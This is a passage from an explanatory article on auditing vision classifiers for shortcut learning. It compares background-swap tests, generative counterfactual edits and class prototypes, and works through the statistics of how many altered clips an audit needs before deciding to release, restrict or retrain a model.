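The average gap understates the effect of the worst backgrounds. For 87.5 percent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier assign the object to the background's group. With one insect background, the ResNet-50 trained on nine groups classified 52 percent of non-insect objects as insects. An auditor worried about ballparks should therefore test a range of real ballpark backgrounds and look at the worst result as well as the average.

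A low score on Mixed-Rand may also mean that the cutout is hard to recognize. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) controls for this by placing cutouts on plain black, plain white and noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs. If a model recognizes a cutout on all three but fails to recognize it on a lawn, the cutout isn't the problem.

### Do newer and larger models do better?

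Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, although they were also better at guessing the group from the background alone. Recent results are mixed. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports ImageNet-9 results for several image encoders trained to match pictures with text. One trained with the SigLIP method scored 96.44 percent on the originals, 89.41 on Mixed-Same and 78.35 on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 11 points between the last two. The classifier on top of the encoder learned from the nine-group photographs, so the fair comparison is with the ResNet-50 trained on nine groups, whose gap was 14.3 points, and the improvement since 2020 is modest.

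More pretraining doesn't always help. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), models with advanced pretraining such as DINOv2 had larger gaps than ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet. A model that learns to mask parts of the image had the smallest gap, 2.4 points, and beat larger networks. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were more accurate but still made errors caused by the background, while models trained on more carefully selected data relied less on the background. Training data and model design seem to matter at least as much as size. None of these studies covers the strongest commercial systems of late 2026.

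### Editing one detail at a time

Pasting works for backgrounds, but many cues are harder to cut out. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, used generative models to edit photographs through their captions:

1. One model writes a caption for a test photograph.
2. A language model changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium, such as photograph or sculpture.
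3. Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption while keeping the rest as similar as it can.
4. Automatic filters remove captions that change the correct label and images that don't match the edit.

The researchers tested 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues. As a control, they had the image generator reproduce each photograph without an edit:

| Model | Original | Reproduced | Edited |
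|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

Passing a photograph through the generator without editing it had almost no effect, so the drops came from the edits. Changes to the background affected the models' confidence most.

LANCE can also find possible shortcuts. The researchers grouped similar edits and looked for the groups that lowered confidence most. They found that ResNet-50's "dog sled" label depended on the breed of dog. When an edit turned the huskies into schnauzers, the network no longer recognized the sled. Nobody had to name breed as a possible shortcut in advance, but the language model did have to generate an edit that changed it.

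Some of the edits were flawed. Fifteen people rated 50 of them and considered the original label still plausible for 95 percent. If 5 percent of all the edited images no longer showed the object, and ResNet-50 would otherwise have been right on about 80 percent of those, these flawed edits alone could explain about four of the six points it lost. Background edits had the lowest success rating, 3.3 out of 5, because they sometimes altered the wrong region.

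Some edits also introduced the generator's stereotypes. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" altered the person's apparent gender and added muscles, and changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. If the classifier's prediction changed after such an edit, the auditor could not tell which alteration caused it. For the class "space bar", one edit turned the typewriter into a stapler, so the prediction should have changed.

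Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting for a related reason. Because insects often sit on flowers, a program that fills a gap in a flower might put an insect there and so restore the object the researchers wanted to remove.

### The smallest change that produces another label

LANCE makes an edit and then checks the model's answer. A *diffusion counterfactual* instead starts with the answer the auditor wants and searches for an edit that produces it. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) require that the classifier confidently give the new label and that the edited image look real and differ as little as possible from the original.

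They add noise to a real photograph $x_0$ until it is halfway to pure static, then let a diffusion model remove the noise step by step. At each step, they push the image in the direction

$$g=0.1\,\frac{\nabla \log p_k(x)}{\|\nabla \log p_k(x)\|}-0.15\,\frac{\nabla d(x,x_0)}{\|\nabla d(x,x_0)\|}$$

The first term raises the probability of the chosen class $k$. The second keeps the image close to the original, where $d$ is the sum of absolute pixel differences. The diffusion model is not given the class name, which reduces the risk that it adds grass just because the target is a horse.

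A class prototype starts from noise or gray, so an auditor has no original image to compare it with and has to guess which parts matter. A counterfactual is an altered photograph, so the auditor can use its differences from the original as evidence. If only the flowers have changed and the classifier's answer goes from "fly" to "bee", changing the flowers was enough to change this answer.

This comparison can separate models that share a prototype. For example, the earlier action model, $0.9a+0.1s$, and scene model, $0.1a+0.9s$, could both be tested on an image of a violinist in a living room, where the action and scene strengths are both 0. If the baseball label requires a score of 0.5, and equal changes to $a$ and $s$ count as equally large edits, the smallest edit for the action model raises $a$ to about 0.56 without changing the room, while the smallest for the scene model raises $s$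 to about 0.56 without adding a swing.

But adding a lawn changes far more pixels than adding a bat. If the penalty for changing the scene is ten times the penalty for changing the action, the edit with the lowest penalty for the scene model is a full swing with a field of strength 0.44. From this edit, an auditor could easily mistake the scene model for one that relies mainly on the action. A penalty on pixel differences therefore suits small cues better than scenes.

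Augustin and colleagues found several probable shortcuts. Edits toward "tench", a fish, added human faces and hands, because many training photographs show an angler holding the catch. Edits toward "white shark" added the bars of a diving cage, and edits toward "bee" added flowers but no bee. Edits toward "tiger cat" added a tiger's face, which led the researchers to find actual tigers in the training photographs for that class. This is more a labeling error than a shortcut, but an auditor would want to know about it too.

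They present these cues as examples and don't count how often each appeared. The tench and shark cues appeared consistently only in a network trained to resist adversarial examples, and only some of the time in two ordinary networks. Following an ordinary network's own gradient produces changes people can't see, so Augustin and colleagues instead use the gradient of a resistant network, adjusted to lie within 30 degrees of the inspected network's own. Each step still tends to raise the inspected network's score, but some of the visible content may come from the resistant network. Trying three different resistant networks changed the results very little, which eases this concern.

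In one study, 20 machine-learning researchers judged that 62 percent of the edited images had meaningful features of the new class, but that only 35 percent looked realistic. The method could also fail when the original image looked very different from the target class. For example, an image of a violinist in a living room may be a poor starting point for "playing baseball" compared with one of someone playing with a ball in a park.

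### Checking what an edit changed

Reading the differences by eye is slow. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, pass each edited image to other classifiers instead. If an edit made to lower classifier $f_b$'s output also changes classifier $f_1$'s output, the two may rely on the same feature. They measure this by the relative change:

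$$\frac{f_1(x')-f_1(x)}{f_b(x')-f_b(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the original, as reproduced by the image model, and $x'$ is the edited version. To check the method, they planted a shortcut by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to that of a "smiling" classifier. In their example, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The method also distinguished features a classifier uses from those that are only correlated with its label. The labels "male" and "big nose" often occurred together in the data, but edits for one had little effect on the other.

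An auditor of the baseball model could use a lawn detector in the same way. However, this requires a separate classifier for every suspected cue, and each classifier may have shortcuts of its own. The face classifiers that Cohen and colleagues used differed only in their last layer, so an edit could change the outputs of two of them together through a shared feature that had nothing to do with eyebrows.

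Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare each image with a version from which they have removed the cue, and record how much the class score falls:

$$\Delta=z_k(x)-z_k(x^{-c})$$

Altering test images detects reliance on a cue even when the label stays the same. Researchers also found that deep inside a network, replacing the activations at the cue's original location may no longer undo the cue's effect, because its influence has spread. Changing the input is therefore a safer test than changing late activations there.

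Wang and Lu discard pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content or left conspicuous artifacts, and any auditor should do the same. They also discard pairs in which removing the cue had little effect. That suits their study, which follows the influence of cues that matter. But an auditor who wants to measure how often a ballpark decides the answer has to keep those pairs, because they are the cases in which the ballpark didn't decide it.

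## How do prototypes and counterfactual test sets compare in an audit before deployment?

A class prototype can suggest a shortcut that nobody suspected, and a counterfactual test set can confirm a suspected one and measure how often it determines the model's answer. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) argues that a practical audit method should work without shortcut annotations and produce a number that describes a whole dataset. Neither prototypes nor counterfactual test sets meet both requirements.

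The costs below assume ten prototypes per class, or 300 altered clips that a person checks for 30 seconds each:

| | Class prototypes | Counterfactual test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone name the suspect first? | No, but someone has to notice the cue in the picture | Yes |
| Data needed | None for some methods, real images or clips for others | Clips to alter, and new backgrounds or a generator |
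| Access to the model | Usually the weights, sometimes only probabilities | Only the model's answers |
| Cost per class | About 7 minutes of computing for images (VITAL), over 10 hours for video (LEAPS) | Little computing, about 2.5 hours of checking per cue |
| Is the result a number? | No, a person interprets a picture | Yes, an error rate with a margin |
| Typical misses | Styles, cues hidden by stronger features, backgrounds that look normal | Any cue that nobody thought to change |
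| Typical false alarms | Details added by the regularizer, the generator or the real clip that guides the search | Errors caused by pasting or by objects left in the background |
| Discovery | Yes, unreliably | Only among the cues on the list |
| Confirmation | No | Yes |
| Measurement | No | Yes, for the cue and kind of clip tested |

It is hard to estimate how often prototypes miss a shortcut or raise a false alarm. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, came closest to doing so for natural cues. For each of 90 ImageNet classes, they took the five internal features that mattered most and searched for prompts whose images activated both the feature and the class. A segmentation program checked ten images per feature for the object. If the object filled too little of the images on average, the program classified the feature as spurious.

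For animate classes, the program agreed with human annotators more than 80 percent of the time when the annotators had marked all five features as spurious, or none of them. For classes with a mixture, agreement fell to about 50 percent, the rate expected by chance on a two-way choice. Pennisi and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the annotations. They may be right, but the agreement rate doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

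They also found that an image generator can hide a cue as well as add one. Their prompt search for "bee" produced flowers without a bee. The older generator that Nguyen and colleagues used still produced bees, so an auditor using it would have seen nothing wrong.

### The case for synthesis

Casper and colleagues argue that tools that depend on a dataset can't reveal failures caused by features missing from that dataset. A test set has the same limitation. If none of its clips shows a violinist on a baseball field, testing on it can't show what the model does with one. Prototype synthesis doesn't need such a clip because it builds its own input. Tagade and Rumbelow add that developers can make prototypes during training and correct the data before they finish the model.

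Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, provide the best evidence for this argument. They used a diffusion model to search for images on which two classifiers disagree, by maximizing

$$p_f(k\mid x)-p_g(k\mid x)$$

where $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give class $k$. With CLIP as $f$ and an ordinary ImageNet network as $g$, the search produced a spoon on a wooden table that CLIP labeled "wooden spoon", a stone bridge that it labeled "steel arch bridge", and a waffle that it labeled "waffle iron". The researchers then found similar real photographs, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them.

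This shows that synthesis can find real failures that an auditor's own test set lacks. Augustin and colleagues found the confirming photographs in LAION-5B, a huge public collection, so examples of the failures already existed, but nobody had known to look for them. The method can find only failures that the diffusion model can draw.

Searching for inputs on which two classifiers disagree may suit an audit better than making a class prototype, because the search moves away from typical examples of the class. But it needs a second classifier without the same fault, which an auditor of the action model would rarely have.

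### The case for altered test sets

An auditor needs to know what the model does when the scene and the action conflict, and an altered clip tests this directly. An auditor can't determine this from a prototype, because two models with the same prototype can give opposite answers for a violinist in a ballpark. Testing with altered clips also works on a model that the auditor can access only through an interface, and another auditor can repeat the test and compare the figures.

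The auditor can name the cue more easily for scene bias than for other shortcuts, by going through the model's action labels and testing the usual background of each one. Synthesis is most useful for cues that can't be found this way, such as a broadcaster's logo, a uniform or a habitual movement like the backward step in the "kicking" videos.

### Has anyone run both on the same shortcuts?

No published study seems to have compared how well the two methods find the same natural shortcuts. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, ran both on the same models, but with planted cues. They added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to the images in four small image datasets, in a different place for each class, then trained three kinds of network. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the square and much lower on images without it. Vision transformers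 lost the most accuracy, followed by simple fully connected networks and then convolutional networks.

Suhail and Sethi also trained a generator to reconstruct what each network had learned. They judged by eye that the squares dominated the transformers' images and that the convolutional networks' images showed the most meaningful shapes. The two methods therefore ranked the networks in the same order, but two random rankings of three networks would match one time in six. They also knew what they had planted, and they left natural shortcuts to future work.

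Neuhaus and colleagues used both synthesized images and test photographs to study natural shortcuts such as the bird feeder. They collected the test photographs only for cues they had already found, so these couldn't reveal any they had missed. They also note that the training photographs and the components of the class score were "in principle sufficient" to identify the cues. The synthesized images mainly helped them judge whether a cue was harmful. The study's 322 features are therefore weaker evidence that synthesis can discover shortcuts than they first appear.

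*DEXTER* compares finding shortcuts with and without data. On Waterbirds, retraining based on the words it found gave 90.5 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 62.6 percent after ordinary training. A method that takes keywords from the captions of misclassified photographs reached 90.7 percent, and LADDER, which also uses the data, reached 92.4 percent. Searching without data was therefore nearly as useful here. But the cue in Waterbirds is a well-known one, a pasted background, and the comparison measures how well retraining repairs the model, not how many shortcuts each method finds.

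### Writing down suspects before testing

Suppose the action model has 50 labels, and an archive wants to use it to index footage by what people are doing. An audit could go as follows:

1. Synthesize about ten clips for each label, using more than one method and several random starts. Include some searches guided by a clip with the wrong scene, such as a swing in a living room.
2. For each label, write down any cue that isn't part of the action, and what should happen if the model relies on it.
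3. Add suspects from other sources, including the usual background of every label, the training clips and the model's known mistakes.
4. Check the suspects against existing clips where possible.
5. Build altered clips for each suspect, with controls.
6. Compare the results with a limit chosen in advance, and decide.

Tagade and Rumbelow's mortarboard test is a good model for step 2 because they predicted both the condition (a visible face) and the wrong label ("academic gown"). For baseball, the entry might read: "The prototype shows grass and a dirt diamond. More than 5 percent of clips of people doing something else on a baseball field will get the label 'playing baseball.'"

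Writing down the suspected cue before the test prevents the auditor from changing it to fit the results. Testing more cues also raises the chance of a false positive. If an auditor runs independent tests on nine cues that the model doesn't use, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 37 percent.

### How much does a flagged prototype prove?

The answer depends on three numbers that nobody has measured for action models. Assume that 20 percent of labels have a shortcut, that prototypes lead the auditor to flag half of those, and that the auditor also flags 10 percent of the others. Then

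$$P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.1}\approx 0.56$$

$$P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{no flag})=\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.9}\approx 0.12$$

In a set of 50 labels, ten have a shortcut. The auditor flags five of those ten and four that have none. The remaining 41 labels appear to have no shortcut, but five of them do.

The starting probability of 20 percent is close to the rate in ImageNet, where Neuhaus and colleagues found at least one spurious feature in 233 of 1,000 classes. The 50 percent hit rate is near the best survey result for planted triggers, 49 percent, although those participants chose from eight options. The 10 percent false-alarm rate is a guess. If it were 30 percent, a flag would raise the probability only from 20 to 29 percent.

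Since four of the nine flags are false, a flag is a good reason to test a label but a poor reason to retrain the model. A clean prototype is an even weaker reason to skip testing, because an auditor who tested only the flagged labels would miss half of the shortcuts. The background test should therefore cover all 50 labels. The flags are more useful for deciding which labels need larger tests and which cues to change besides the background.

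### Checking suspects on existing clips

Building altered clips takes work, so it makes sense to look first for natural exceptions. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method of this kind for classifiers of text. For a cue and its associated label $k$, it computes

$$r_{\text{present}}=P(\hat y=k \mid \text{cue present},\ y\neq k)$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $y$ is the correct one. In the audit, this is how often the model answers "playing baseball" for clips that show a ballpark but a different action. A statistical test then compares this rate with the rate when the cue is absent, and only cues that raise the rate go on to the counterfactual stage.

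Like a search through the model's mistakes, this test could wrongly rule out the worst shortcuts, because the collection may contain too few exceptions for a significant result. *UNMASK* also uses training examples, and a model may have memorized the exceptions it saw in training. For the action model, the auditor should use held-out clips and keep any suspected shortcut that had too few exceptions to test.

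A positive result isn't enough either, because clips with a ballpark may differ from other clips in several ways. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) gives an example from language-model training data. A classifier could detect a real statistical difference in the data, but the researchers found no measurable difference in how much models relied on a shortcut. They recommend following a quick check of this kind with a causal intervention, which in this audit means changing the background.

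### Building the swapped clips

To test the suspected baseball shortcut, the auditor cuts people out of 300 clips of other actions and places them, along with objects such as a violin, on ballpark backgrounds. These backgrounds should contain no bats or fielders. The auditor also places the same cutouts on ordinary parks to control for the effects of damaged cutouts and of grass in general. Human reviewers then check that the original actions are still recognizable.

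Suppose the model answers "playing baseball" for 30 of the 300 ballpark clips and three of the park clips, and the people in those three clips are among the 30. The ballpark then changed the answer for 27 people, or 9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 12 percent. This is good evidence that the model relies on something specific to ballparks.

The auditor can also check how well the counterfactual test set measures reliance on a cue. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes training classifiers on three datasets with increasing correlation between a cue and a label, then flipping the cue with a diffusion model and measuring how much the classifiers' confidence changes. For the action model, the auditor could train small models on data in which 50, 75 and 100 percent of baseball clips show a field. If the background error didn't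 rise with that share, the swapped clips would be a poor measure of reliance on the field.

### How many clips are enough?

Now suppose that none of the 300 people on ballparks gets the label "playing baseball". If the true error rate is $p$ and the clips are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ clips is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

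$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The limit is about 1 percent for 300 clips and about 10 percent for 30. A shortcut that determines the result for 5 percent of such clips would produce no errors in a set of 30 about one time in five, but almost never in a set of 300.

The usual formula for a margin of error fails when the auditor finds no errors. It multiplies the observed rate by one minus that rate, so the margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the model never makes the mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the formula is also unreliable in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 test items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For zero errors, the two-sided Wilson interval gives slightly higher limits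 of 1.3 percent for 300 clips and 11.4 percent for 30.

The limit applies only to the cue and kind of clip tested. If the auditor spreads 300 clips evenly over the backgrounds of all 50 labels, each background gets six, and six clips without an error are compatible with a true error rate as high as 39 percent. Zhou and colleagues report a rate of zero for CLIP on "playing clarinet" backgrounds, but their percentages for that background fit a sample of 55 clips, which would allow a true rate as high as 5 percent.

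Clips are also not independent if they share a person or a background. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions could make the standard errors of language-model tests more than three times as large. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent items, so 300 clips would count as only about 33 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 1 to about 9 percent. If there are no errors, the auditor can't estimate this effect from the results, because every clip has the same result. The safest approach is to use each person and each ballpark only once.

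### Release, restrict, retrain or test further

The acceptable error rate depends on how often the conflict will occur. Suppose 2 percent of the archive's clips show baseball, all of which the model recognizes, and 1 percent show something else happening in a ballpark. If the model labels 30 percent of the second group "playing baseball", it mislabels only 0.3 percent of all clips, but 13 percent of the results in a search for baseball will be wrong. With an error rate of 5 percent instead of 30, about 2.4 percent of the results would be wrong, which the archive might accept.

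If the model made no errors on 300 independent ballpark clips, that would justify release as far as ballparks are concerned, provided that it still recognizes the same people on ordinary backgrounds. Otherwise it may have avoided "playing baseball" only because it failed to recognize anything. The result wouldn't rule out shortcuts based on uniforms, logos or the backgrounds of other labels. A prototype that shows no sign of a shortcut doesn't justify release on its own, because the chance of a shortcut would still be 12 percent under the earlier assumptions.

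If the model fails the tests for ballparks but passes those for other scenes, the archive could still use it and send every ballpark clip labeled "playing baseball" to a person for review. This is practical when only a few backgrounds have high error rates, but less so if the tests find a different cue for every label.

A confirmed error rate well above the limit justifies retraining. Zhou and colleagues pasted people from their training clips onto unrelated photographs of places and added the results to the training data. The background error of Slow-Only fell from 23.4 to 14.4 percent, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 49.9 to 46.6 percent. A version that also received the segmented person as a second input improved more, from 20.4 to 7.7 percent, but its accuracy dropped from 52.2 to 39.7 percent. Neither model would meet a limit of 5 percent. The shortcut may have produced some of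 the lost accuracy. The auditor has to test a retrained model on new people and new ballparks, since it may have learned to handle the old ones.

**More tests** are needed when a flagged prototype has no altered test, a clean result comes from only 30 clips, or the error rate is unclear. If 12 of 300 clips get the wrong label, the observed rate is 4 percent, but the Wilson interval runs from 2.3 to 6.9 percent, so the auditor can't tell whether the true rate is below 5 percent. Four times as many clips would make the interval about half as wide. If a flagged label passes the ballpark test, the auditor should look at the prototype again before calling it a false alarm, because the model may be responding to something else in the picture, such as a cap or the batter's stance.
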